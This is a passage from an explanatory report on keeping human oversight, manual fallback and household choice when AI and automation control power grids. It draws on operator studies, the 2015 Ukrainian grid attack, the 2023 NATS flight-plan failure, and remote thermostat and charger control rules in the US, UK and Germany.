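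The participant faced seven scenarios of varying difficulty, each once with ACAT and once without, over three part-days. A chest harness recorded heartbeats, because the intervals between them become more regular when mental workload rises. All the heart-rate measures indicated a higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios, and some did in a fourth. They indicated a lower workload with ACAT in a fifth scenario and gave conflicting results in a sixth. The researchers left out the seventh because the participant solved it from memory before they had enough data.

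One participant is too few to generalise from, and memory may have affected other scenarios too, since the participant saw each of them twice. Wenskovitch and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method. Still, the result isn't strange. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decision anyway and then also had to check the computer. A higher workload may even be a good sign, since one would expect it from someone who was actually checking the advice, and a tool that made the work feel effortless would deserve some suspicion.

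### When there is too much to check

The staffing that an approval process needs is easy to estimate:

$$\text{people needed} = \frac{\text{recommendations per hour} \times \text{minutes per check}}{\text{minutes each person can spare per hour}}$$

If software makes 40 recommendations an hour and each takes 3 minutes to check, checking them all takes 120 minutes, or two people working full time. Operators have other work, so if each can spare only 20 minutes an hour, the company needs six. If the company assigns one person to the task full time, she has 90 seconds for each recommendation. If she can spare only 20 minutes an hour, she has 30 seconds for each, and her approval is mostly a formality.

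Faster software doesn't by itself give operators more time to judge its recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in less than three seconds, which its developers say leaves the operator more time for her own evaluation. This is true if she would otherwise have to search for options herself. But if the company uses the speed to produce more recommendations, her evaluation becomes the bottleneck.

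The workload at the worst moments is also higher than the hourly average. If a storm produces 20 of the 40 recommendations within ten minutes, checking them in that time would take six people. Each recommendation also has a deadline, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call the "last time to decide" in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025). For the overloaded line in the earlier illustration, the operator has 12 minutes before the power station must start to respond. If she first checks four other recommendations at 3 minutes each, she has no time left for this one.

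A company can reduce the load by grouping recommendations about the same problem, leaving out minor ones, and automating small reversible actions within limits that people set, as the earlier method for allocating decisions suggests. With 10 recommendations an hour instead of 40, checking would take 30 minutes of each hour. The software also has to put urgent recommendations first, which gives it some influence over what the operator notices.

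*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) also proposes saving operators' attention with a single interface that organises information around their tasks instead of around alarms. Operators now have to link information from many screens and decide for themselves what comes first. The interface could shorten each check, although the paper doesn't measure by how much. A company could find out by timing its own operators on past cases, preferably before it buys the software.

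### Practising the work that software does

Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. An experienced operator who does not practice gradually becomes more like an inexperienced one. People also recall best the knowledge they use often, and they remember little of what they learned in a classroom without practical exercises. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants in 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have had those skills.

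Grid companies now face a similar problem. Mussi and colleagues write that when a line is overloaded, grid engineers mostly explore possible solutions by hand and test them in a simulation. This is slow, but it teaches them how the grid will respond. If an AI assistant does the exploring, they lose that practice. CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, similarly warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with less understanding of how AI-driven results affect operations. Within months, the clinicians mentioned earlier had lost some of their skill at detecting tumours.

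Bainbridge's first suggestion was that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She realised that some readers would find this laughable, and recommended simulator practice as the alternative. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies, for example by using rare events that the instructor knows about and the operator doesn't.

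On a transmission grid, an operator could practise by solving one of the day's overloads before she sees the software's answer. This adds little risk if she has time and tests her plan in a simulation before anyone carries it out. It takes a few minutes and may produce a slightly worse solution. Operators may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She thought that people need to know they can take over, and that without this knowledge the job is a miserable combination of boredom and great responsibility.

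American rules require some of this training. After the 2003 blackout, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards. One of these, NERC's PER-003, requires companies to staff the main real-time positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through continuing education. Another, PER-005, requires companies to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train operators for them and verify that they can do them. They must verify operators' ability again within six months of adding or changing a task. Companies with certain responsibilities for the grid's most important limits must also use simulators for emergency training.

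These requirements are stricter than the AI Act's general duty to support AI literacy, but PER-005 only requires a company to verify each ability at least once, which does little to catch a skill that fades over ten years. The company also writes its own task list. If a task on the list is "resolve an overload using the recommendation tool", an operator can pass without resolving one unaided. A company that wants to preserve the skill could list the task twice, with and without the software, and repeat the unaided test every year.

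It is uncertain how much practice operators need. Bainbridge gives good reasons for regular manual work but cites no trial comparing different schedules. She does point out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise on real faults.

### Designs that ask for a judgement

Operators might also stay sharper if the software gave them more to decide than yes or no. GridOptions is the most advanced example in a working control room. TenneT, which runs the transmission grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, uses it to plan how to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include one of the tool's developers at TenneT, call it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission company's control room.

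GridOptions searches for several different kinds of plan, each with a different balance between grid security and simplicity, and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. The idea comes from "evaluative AI", in which a program gives evidence for and against a range of options instead of a recommendation that people can only accept or reject. The operator has to compare the plans, and she carries out the chosen one herself.

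The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* also offers several actions and lets the operator test each in a simulation. But it ranks them, so a busy operator can just take the first one. Unranked plans make that harder, although the operator may still come to prefer one kind and choose it every time.

TenneT's use of GridOptions shows that operators can work with such a tool, but not that they judge better with it than with a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the current version doesn't directly address learning, trust or motivation, and that it still needs a way to show operators how uncertain its results are. In a Delft master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) adds that the tool informs the operator but takes no feedback from her.

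Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a framework meant to change this, which they developed with people from electricity, railway and air-traffic companies. It includes three arrangements. In the first, the software informs and suggests while the operator carries out every action, as with GridOptions. In the second, the software and the operator can both observe, decide and act, and they learn from each other. In the third, the operator directs simple automatic functions and takes finer control when something fails.

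The framework describes four ways the software can support the operator's own learning: explaining its output, letting her explore, prompting her to think, and showing her patterns in her own decisions. A future version of GridOptions could let her enter her own plan and compare it with the software's. It could alert her when it recommends an action she has never seen, or prompt her to check whether a plan fits what she knows about the grid. It might also show her that she tends to avoid a certain kind of switching.

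These are sensible ideas, and the comparison with her own plan would give the operator practice during ordinary work. But the paper only describes how the framework would apply to GridOptions and reports no trial with operators. Learning in both directions is also risky, because software that learns from an operator who has begun to approve everything will treat her approvals as evidence that it was right. Mussi and colleagues recognise that real examples of such joint learning are still limited.

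There is better evidence about explanations and prior judgement, though none of it comes from grid operators. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound well considered. Explanations are probably more useful when they point to something the operator can check for herself, such as a measurement or a simulation result.

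Making people commit to an answer first seems to work better. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People also liked the most effective designs least.

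An operator might reasonably dislike such a step even more on a busy night. The PNNL pilot's operations manual set a 15-minute limit for some low-voltage problems. A company could require operators to give their own judgement first on the next day's plans, and drop the requirement in emergencies. It should still expect complaints, and some operators may type in any answer just to see the software's.

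Wenskovitch and colleagues describe how operators think through a low voltage. The operator looks for the cause, then checks whether nearby equipment could raise the voltage. If not, she looks for a generator that is running or could be started. She considers cutting off customers only if none of these options will work. This suggests that a useful prior judgement might contain the likely cause and one possible action. A form for recording both would take seconds to fill in, and she would see at once if the software had diagnosed a different problem.

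### When many companies use AI

Even if every operator judges her own software well, the grid as a whole can do badly. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) explores this in a simulation at RAND, an American research organisation. The "operators" in the model are companies that generate power and aggregators that buy it for their customers, not control-room staff. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but everyone loses if supply and demand don't match.

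The players take turns to choose an action, such as an amount of power to generate. A player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff from the action, given what the others last did, and $T$ sets how strongly the player favours the best option. Bad choices are unlikely but never impossible. Players with AI could choose from every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their current one.

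The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each level of adoption. With only a few AI players, the total payoff rose and stayed high. When six or more generators and as many aggregators had AI, some runs fell into a much worse state. In the researchers' version of the original model, where players' choices were unrestricted, no run that settled into that state recovered. A player with unrestricted choices could occasionally make a huge mistake, and the next player often couldn't make up for it. Players without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

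The researchers also gave the AI players more frequent turns, fewer lost connections and a stronger preference for the best option, but none of these advantages caused similar harm. Restricting the AI players to small changes made the system stable again, but the final result was about 60 times further from the best possible score than in runs with few AI players. It was still less than a quarter as far from that score as the bad state.

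This working paper by Tapia and colleagues is weak evidence about real grids. It wasn't formally peer reviewed, and they couldn't fully reproduce the results of the model they adapted. They model "AI" as a wider choice of actions with the same tendency to random error. A real program that considered more options might also make fewer bad choices, but the main result doesn't combine more options with fewer errors.

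According to RAND's popular summary of the work, companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. But in the model, those companies simply have fewer actions available. Confusion could well be a problem in practice, but the simulation didn't test it.

The mechanism still deserves attention, because an operator who checks a recommendation against her own network won't see it. A large change may be sound for her company but happen just as three neighbours make the same one. Tapia and colleagues suggest human oversight or limits on what AI may do. In a control room, that could mean capping how much one approved recommendation can change the flow to a neighbouring grid, and requiring a phone call before anyone exceeds the cap.

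## Making override and manual operation possible in practice

An operator who has kept her skills and spots a bad decision still needs some way to act on it. A stop button is not enough, because customers keep using electricity after she presses it and someone or something else has to take over the work.

Suppose an aggregator's software has paused 10,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each because the grid is short of power, and the control-room operator orders the software stopped. If each charger keeps its last instruction, drivers may find their cars uncharged in the morning. If they all return to full power at once, demand jumps by 70 megawatts while the grid is still short. The chargers could instead resume at random moments over half an hour, giving the operator time to find other power, but only if someone has built that in beforehand.

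### Four ways to overrule a machine

People use "override" to mean at least four things: changing one action, changing the system's limits, suspending the system, and running the service without it.

Changing one action usually carries the least risk. An operator might keep one battery full for the evening because she distrusts the forecast. A dispatch program like the one in Texas could undo her choice at its next run, minutes later, so it has to treat the choice as fixed. Her change could also do harm if the rest of the plan relied on that battery. If there is time, the software should recalculate and show her the result before she confirms.

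Changing a limit affects every later decision, so it suits problems that last for hours, such as a damaged line that can carry only part of its usual load. Tightening a limit is generally safer than loosening one, but it can cause problems elsewhere. Before the Iberian blackout, for example, cutting exports raised the voltage. People also forget temporary settings, as the MISO engineer did in 2003. A reminder to the next shift is probably better than an automatic expiry, because the line may still be damaged when the setting expires.

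Suspending the system is safe if the equipment settles into a state that the remaining controls can handle. Timing matters, as *Exploration of digital platforms and artificial intelligence in the Dutch electricity system* (Kok, Wilbrink et al., 2022) explains using heat pumps. If thousands of them postpone heating in response to the same signal, the homes all cool to the lowest comfortable temperature and the pumps then have to run at once. Researchers have seen this in Dutch field trials. An operator who suspends the controller just before that point loses the software that might have staggered the pumps' restart.

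Running without the system is the hardest, because it can last for months. Functions too fast for people to run by hand need simpler automatic equipment with preset limits as a fallback.

An operator shouldn't be able to switch off that independent protection from the same screen. Companies sometimes need to bypass a relay for testing or repair, but they can require a second person's approval and a visit to the equipment.

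### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They opened switches at more than 50 substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At one company, operators watched the cursors on their own screens move and open the switches.

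The operators took the control systems offline, and the companies sent engineers to work the substations by hand. They restored power in six hours, even though the attackers had tried to prevent this by corrupting the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the switches and by scheduling backup power supplies to turn off, which affected data centres and telephones. The attackers had also flooded one company's call centre with calls, putting it out of action for three hours.

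The US cybersecurity agency CISA gives much the same account in its alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The alert draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the investigators couldn't independently review the technical evidence. Nobody reported that AI was involved in the attack.

More than two months after the six-hour outage, the companies were still operating the substations by hand. Customers had electricity, but the companies had to send someone to a substation for any new fault that needed switching. A company that measured recovery only by counting reconnected customers would have missed that it was much less able to deal with a winter storm.

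The attackers had probably stolen genuine login details, and they used the same kinds of remote tools as the staff. The equipment could not distinguish their commands from an operator's override. Any remote override is therefore also a possible way in for attackers, which is a good reason to keep some manual switches. A hand-operated switch in a substation is slow, but attackers cannot operate it remotely. CISA advises companies to practise plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is working against them. Under that assumption, companies cannot rely on a fallback that begins with a command on the usual screen.

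### One flight plan and seven terminals

The best figures on manual capacity come from air traffic control. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, the conventional, non-AI program that processes flight plans for NATS stopped. NATS controls most air traffic over the United Kingdom. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) contains the findings of a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority, the aviation regulator, set up to investigate.

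The flight plan that stopped the program was for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris and broke no rules. The route passed two navigation points, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, that had the same abbreviation, DVL. The program confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down, as its designers intended, to avoid sending bad data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

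The safe stop worked, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but it was a very poor way to keep flights going. The program usually handled 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff at seven terminals could enter about 60. NATS had terminals at another control centre, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan.

Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but aircraft change speed, height and route, and NATS estimates that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours. NATS and Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic across Europe, limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00 because staff had to concentrate on updating flights already in the air. The limits didn't cover those flights or aircraft from outside the European region. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers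 and others, and the panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Restarting the program didn't help because another system held the faulty plan at the front of a queue and sent it again each time the two reconnected. NATS's engineers fixed this quickly once the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told them to move the plan to a different queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

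NATS could stop everything or do everything by hand, but at the crucial moment it had no way to set aside one flight plan and carry on with the rest. NATS replied that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping completely was safest. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan. Later tests support the panel's view by showing that an earlier version of the same software could do this.

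### What a usable override needs

Someone must have the authority to act without waiting for a meeting. NATS managed the incident through joint decisions, and the panel criticised the lack of a single person in charge. In a grid control room, the operator on shift should be able to suspend a tool herself and explain afterwards. If her company treats every unnecessary suspension as a mistake, she will probably hesitate even when a suspension is needed.

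She also needs to know what the software is doing and what will happen when she stops it. NATS lacked clear documentation of how its systems were connected, and its engineers didn't fully understand what was in the queue. A useful screen for a charging controller would show how many chargers the controller is holding back on each part of the grid, and how much demand would return in the first ten minutes after she stopped it.

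The handover has to fit into the time available:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{take over}} \leq t_{\text{buffer}}$$

Here $t_{\text{reach}}$ is the time it takes to get the right people to the equipment or on the phone, and $t_{\text{buffer}}$ is how long the service can continue safely before they act. NATS's buffer was about two hours. Because it was a public holiday, the engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and arrived 3 hours and 15 minutes after the failure. The first call with the supplier came more than four hours after the failure. However skilled they were, the engineer and the supplier became involved too late to avoid restrictions.

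Technical access is easy to overlook because it normally works. NATS couldn't readily verify that engineer's login details, and the full restart wasn't possible remotely. In Ukraine the usual connection to the substations was gone. Companies should therefore test passwords, keys and spare connections with the main system switched off. They should test telephones the same way, because network companies told Kok and colleagues that grid control needs telecommunications, which need electricity, so a long power cut can disable both.

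The equipment also needs a safe state to return to, suited to what it does. A charger that loses contact might return to a low fixed rate, while a battery might stop. Someone has to choose these settings, store them in the device and check them again as the grid changes, since a rate that was harmless with 20 cars on a street could overload the transformer with 60.

Finally, manual operation requires enough trained people, including at night and on holidays. Skills fade without practice, so an old training record is weak evidence that someone can take over. Operators also need a plan for returning to normal operation. NATS lifted its last flight restrictions more than three and a half hours after the software restarted, and a grid company that reconnected every paused device at once could cause a second emergency.

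### When someone else holds the software

Override and manual operation are harder when the software belongs to another company. In a study of the Netherlands for the national radiocommunications agency, one of the country's AI supervisors, Kok and colleagues found that platforms that run batteries and chargers to balance the national grid can overload local lines. The local network company usually can't see this because much of its grid has no real-time metering.

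Suppose wind power exceeds the country's demand one night. The national system operator pays an aggregator to use some of the excess, and the aggregator starts 200 chargers that happen to be in the same district. National supply and demand now match, but the district's transformer carries an extra 1.4 megawatts. The national operator has no reason to look at the transformer, the aggregator may have no data about it, and the local company may learn of the problem only when equipment disconnects. Kok and colleagues add that a platform could even cause an overload deliberately to earn money by relieving it.

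In May 2022, Dutch local network companies also had limited legal means to direct their customers' devices. The experts in the study said this kind of overload was already happening and rated both its likelihood and its impact as high. Their assessment is informed opinion, drawn from seven interviews and a few workshops rather than a count of overloaded lines.

One remedy lets the local company limit devices without asking the platform. ElaadNL, a foundation for charging infrastructure, was developing Grid Shield, a system that monitors the local grid and reduces charging when necessary. It would also intervene if a hacker started many chargers at once. A project manager there wanted to keep it simple because each extra function makes a failure more likely. Grid Shield could also work against the national operator by cutting charging that the operator has just paid for. The local limit should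 take priority if equipment is about to overload, but the national operator then needs to know immediately so that it can find a replacement.

Manual intervention sometimes fails simply because no one answers the phone. A strategist at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, described a 1 May when the Netherlands needed more reserve power. It was a normal working day there but a holiday in much of Europe, where many of the responsible companies had their offices. They had offered almost no reserve, and TenneT couldn't reach them by telephone.

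### Which contract terms help

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on buying such software. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote this non-binding guidance. Operational technology means the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies warn that suppliers increasingly build AI into such equipment, sometimes in ways that require an internet connection.

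The guidance advises companies buying a product to negotiate a contract that discloses its AI features, and to find out where the models run. A supplier that discovers the AI may give bad advice or take a wrong action should warn the buyer. Buyers should ask whether the product can work on their own premises or without a constant connection. The contract should state when the buyer can turn AI features off and leave that control with the buyer. The guidance also calls for a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, and advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop.

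These are good terms, but the agencies' list of demands for suppliers doesn't include advance notice of ordinary updates or help with leaving a supplier. The air-traffic failure shows why updates matter. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the flight-plan software in 2021. Tests in June 2024 found that the 2018 version had a check, missing from the new one, that would have sent the problem plan to a person and continued processing the others. NATS had not known that the check existed, so advance notice of the update would have done little to help. NATS needed a list of what the supplier had removed and its own tests of how the new version behaved when it failed.

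A system operator could therefore ask for the following:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
| Access | Live data on what the software is doing in each part of the grid, and records that the operator can keep |
| Updates | Advance notice, a list of added and removed functions, time to test, and a way to return to the previous version |
| Suspension | A control that the operator can use without the supplier's servers, with agreed settings for every device afterwards |
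| Emergency help | A qualified person who answers within minutes at any hour, and joint exercises |
| Changing supplier | Open communication standards, a usable copy of data and settings, and continued service during the move |

The right to return to an old version needs an exception for security fixes, because the old version may contain the weakness the supplier has just fixed. Emergency help also creates a risk if the supplier keeps a permanent connection to the control system. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised against such connections and recommended time-limited access controlled by the operator. The supplier can then help within minutes, but only when the operator allows access.

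Changing supplier can be harder when the current one knows more than its competitors. Vattenfall installed many of Amsterdam's public chargers, and one interviewee told Kok and colleagues that running such a network reveals what future work will cost. Competitors have less of this information when they bid in the next tender. The researchers recommend contracts that make both the data and the analysis available to them. Open standards also help because they let a new supplier take over the existing chargers without replacing their electronics.

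Contracts can't always make override possible. A local network company may have no contract with the aggregator whose devices overload its lines, so its power to intervene has to come from a regulator or from the terms on which customers connect to the grid. And if one platform controls most of a country's flexible devices, an operator with the right to suspend it would have good reason not to, because doing so could remove the flexibility that keeps the grid stable. The operator can keep that right useful by buying flexibility from several companies that don't share the same software, or by owning some reserves itself.

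### How much can people do by hand?

"We can run it manually" is a common answer to worries about dependence, and it means little without numbers. The manual fallback is the share of normal service that available staff can sustain, together with how long they can sustain it. A first estimate is

$$M(t) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{n(t)\,r}{D(t)}\right)$$

where $n(t)$ is the number of trained people at work with the equipment they need, $r$ is the number of tasks each can complete safely in an hour, and $D(t)$ is the number of tasks per hour that normal service requires.

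For NATS, seven terminals and 60 plans an hour give an $r$ of about 8.6, or one plan every seven minutes at each terminal. The normal rate was 750 plans an hour, so $M$ is 60 divided by 750, or 8%. Raising $M$ would have required both more terminals and more people trained to use them, since the second control centre showed that terminals without trained people would not have helped.

How long a company can keep up manual operation depends on how it schedules shifts. Suppose a distributor loses remote control of 50 substations, each of which needs one person present, and has 60 trained engineers. If it sends them all out together, it can cover every substation (100%) for 12 hours before everyone needs to sleep. In two 12-hour shifts, it can cover 30 substations (60%), perhaps for a week or two. If engineers work a normal 40-hour week, each substation needs 4.2 people to fill all 168 hours,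 so the company can cover only 14 (28%). All three percentages are correct, so giving the share of substations a company can run by hand is misleading without a duration.

The estimate is likely to be optimistic. In a crisis $D$ tends to rise, because airlines send in new flight plans to avoid the disruption and a damaged grid needs more switching, while $r$ falls because tired people work more slowly. The estimate also depends on which tasks the company counts. A substation with its switches closed delivers electricity with nobody in it, so the Ukrainian distributors could supply everyone while having far less capacity to respond to the next fault. They would need one figure for supplying customers and another for responding to faults. The best way to get either figure is an exercise with the software switched off, first at a quiet time and then, when it is safe, during a busier period.

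### Paying for people who may never be needed

The panel asked NATS why it didn't keep more staff for manual work. NATS estimated that providing 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 extra people, working around the clock for the seven busiest months. The annual cost would be £10.75 million. The staffing estimate looks reasonable, because at seven minutes a plan, 600 plans an hour would need 70 people typing at once, or 210 over three shifts.

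If a failure costs £75 million to £100 million, the extra staff would pay for themselves by completely preventing one every seven to nine years. This is conceivable, since the panel mentions another major NATS failure in December 2014, less than nine years before the 2023 one. But extra flight-plan staff might not have helped in 2014, and 80% capacity would still have left some disruption in 2023. On cost alone, the case for the extra staff is weak, though stronger than one might expect.

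NATS's stronger objection was that so much manual entry would cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk, and the panel accepted this. NATS wasn't a neutral judge, since it would have had to pay for the staff, and the review gives no error rates, but the claim is plausible. On a grid, too, an engineer working alone at a substation with the phones down might reconnect a line that colleagues are repairing. Running safely at 8% can be better than running at 80% with frequent mistakes, especially if the company chooses the 8% well. NATS's staff picked out individual flights, particularly those with some priority, that could safely depart without waiting for one of the few slots. A grid company can similarly decide in advance which hospitals and water pumps its limited crews will serve first.

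Faster repair may also be cheaper than more manual capacity. NATS had its first call with Frequentis Comsoft at 12:39, and automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes later. If the same steps had followed a call at 09:30, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, before the most severe limits began. An earlier call might have taken longer to produce an answer, because the supplier said that NATS's engineers had already done work that helped it rule out other causes. But a rule to phone the supplier within an hour costs almost nothing, whereas keeping a more specialised engineer on site at all times would have needed 102 extra staff and up to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this staffing might not be justified all year but recommended better cover at busy times.

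Grid companies face a similar choice between keeping crews, buying simpler backup equipment and making the main system easier to repair. Crews are most valuable where the work is slow enough for people to do and the automatic system could be out of service for a long time, as in Ukraine. They can also do maintenance on ordinary days, provided their employer lets them practise the emergency work too.

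## Protecting the choices of households whose devices are controlled remotely

A power company can keep engineers on call in case its software fails, but a household whose heating or car charger is controlled by someone else may have only a button in an app and the terms of a contract. The amount of choice these give users varies widely, even between programmes that use similar technology.

### From the control room to the thermostat

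Most thermostat programmes involve several companies. When the utility that supplies the electricity expects demand to be too high, it alerts the thermostat's maker or an aggregator, whose servers send each thermostat a new target temperature. Google describes this chain in its agreement for Rush Hour Rewards, a programme for its Nest thermostats. In its AC Rewards programme, Xcel Energy, a large American utility, has either raised the target, for instance from 71 to 73 °F (a change of about 1 °C), or repeatedly switched the air conditioner off for 15 minutes and back on for 15.

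How much people notice when a device is turned down remotely depends on whether it stores energy. A water heater with a full tank can go without power for hours, and so can a car that isn't leaving until morning. A heat pump can usually be off for less time, because the house holds only some warmth. Infrared heaters can hardly be interrupted at all. According to dena, the German energy agency, Germany leaves direct electric heaters out of its remote-control scheme because they have no heat store, so turning them down would make people much less comfortable.

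A price signal leaves the decision to the household. If power costs more between five and eight in the evening, a driver can wait or pay extra to charge her car, and no company stops her. If she has set her charger to start automatically when power is cheap, the software is following her own instruction. But a rich household can ignore high prices more easily than a poor one, and the network company can't be sure how many people will respond. Demand may even reach a new peak when the cheap period begins.

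Little of this remote control needs AI. Raising a thermostat's target by two degrees takes a fixed command, and a charger that waits for off-peak hours only needs a timer. AI is more useful for predicting when each driver will leave or how many households will override on a hot day. Households lose the same choice whether or not AI is used, but AI could change which of them bear the burden. A program that learned which households rarely object might adjust their devices more often, which a fixed rotation would not do.

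### When Xcel locked the thermostats

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy stopped some Colorado customers from overriding its control of their thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers lost control for hours while it was over 90 °F (32 °C) outside. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. One resident, Tony Talarico, found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C), based on their own readings.

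The 22,000 were everyone enrolled in the programme, out of 1.3 million Xcel electricity customers in Colorado, according to WPXI. They had joined voluntarily for a $100 credit and $25 a year. An Xcel vice president told Denver7 that they had agreed to give up some control. Calma, a science reporter, writes that Xcel had said on its website that customers couldn't override its control during rare emergency events.

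But this was the first lock-out in the programme's six years. Talarico said he could normally override such events and had no idea he might be unable to. The house was also his partner's, so he may not have been the person who accepted the terms. Xcel had some warning that its explanations needed improvement. In April 2022 its subsidiary Public Service Company of Colorado responded to an evaluation of the programme by promising, in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), to communicate better about enrolment and events.

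Xcel's 2019 terms for the same programme in Minnesota show how an emergency clause can work. Customers could opt out of most events, and Xcel had historically called no more than ten a season. They could not opt out of a "mandatory event", which Xcel would call only after an official alert that the area could no longer meet its expected demand. Xcel would notify them by e-mail. The terms set no maximum indoor temperature, and Xcel could change them at any time. Customers who had received a free thermostat and left within two years had to pay either for its removal or for the device and its installation.

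The lock-out was easier to defend than how customers found out about it. A utility that runs short of power and can't reduce demand in other ways has to cut off whole neighbourhoods, and people there have no override either. People are better off in a home at 26 °C than in one without electricity. But this is a reason to ask customers about lock-outs directly, in a separate question and perhaps with a higher payment for agreeing. A utility could also set an indoor temperature at which the cooling always comes back on.

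### What British and German law guarantee

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, as made in December 2021, cover most private car chargers sold in Great Britain from 30 June 2022. These chargers must be able to respond to remote commands, but the owner must be able to override them unless doing so could endanger someone's health or safety. Most also come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which the owner can change or remove.

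Other requirements also protect the owner's choice. The charge point must still be able to charge a car if it loses its connection, and it must keep its smart functions if the owner changes electricity supplier. It also waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts, so that thousands of chargers don't switch on together, but the owner can cancel the wait.

The right to override belongs to the owner, which could be a problem for tenants. UK government guidance counts hiring, lending or leasing a charge point as a sale, so a tenant who leases one may qualify as its owner. It is less clear whether someone who only uses the landlord's charger would qualify. The regulations govern the device rather than the contract, so an aggregator could presumably pay drivers less if they override often.

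Under section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act, local network companies may no longer refuse or delay connecting a new car charger or heat pump because their grid is too weak, according to the country's energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023). In return, they may reduce the device's power when the grid is at risk of overload, and the household can't override the reduction. They normally have to leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts and can't restrict the household's other electricity use.

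The Bundesnetzagentur's *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023) sets the detailed rules for private chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and batteries above 4.2 kilowatts that came into use after 2023. Participation is compulsory, even on a street with plenty of capacity. The network company must base each reduction on current measurements, treat all the participating devices in the area alike, and restore power in steps. If an aggregator's command conflicts with the reduction, the reduction takes priority.

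The final rules limit these reductions to two hours a day under "preventive" control, a temporary method for companies that can't yet measure their networks well enough, but otherwise set no daily limit. vzbv (2022), the German consumer federation, published a study that criticised the lack of a daily limit in the first draft. The study also argued that time-varying network charges should come first, because direct control leaves people no choice each time it is used.

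### What 4.2 kilowatts means for a driver

Suppose the network company holds an 11-kilowatt charger at 4.2 kilowatts for two hours. The car receives

$$(11 - 4.2) \times 2 = 13.6 \text{ kilowatt-hours}$$

less than it otherwise would. At 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, that is about 75 kilometres of driving. The car still gets 8.4 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 47 kilometres, which is close to the regulator's own estimate of 50 kilometres in two hours.

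A car that stays plugged in overnight makes up the difference in about an hour and a quarter once the limit ends. The limit is a real problem for a driver who arrives with a nearly empty battery and has to leave two hours later for a 100-kilometre trip. She could override the reduction in Britain but not in Germany, where she may be able to make another device wait instead.

German households can choose between a separate limit for each device and one limit that a home energy management system divides among them. For $n$ devices, none of them a heat pump or air conditioner above 11 kilowatts, the shared minimum in kilowatts is

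$$P_{\min} = 4.2 + (n-1) \times g \times 4.2$$

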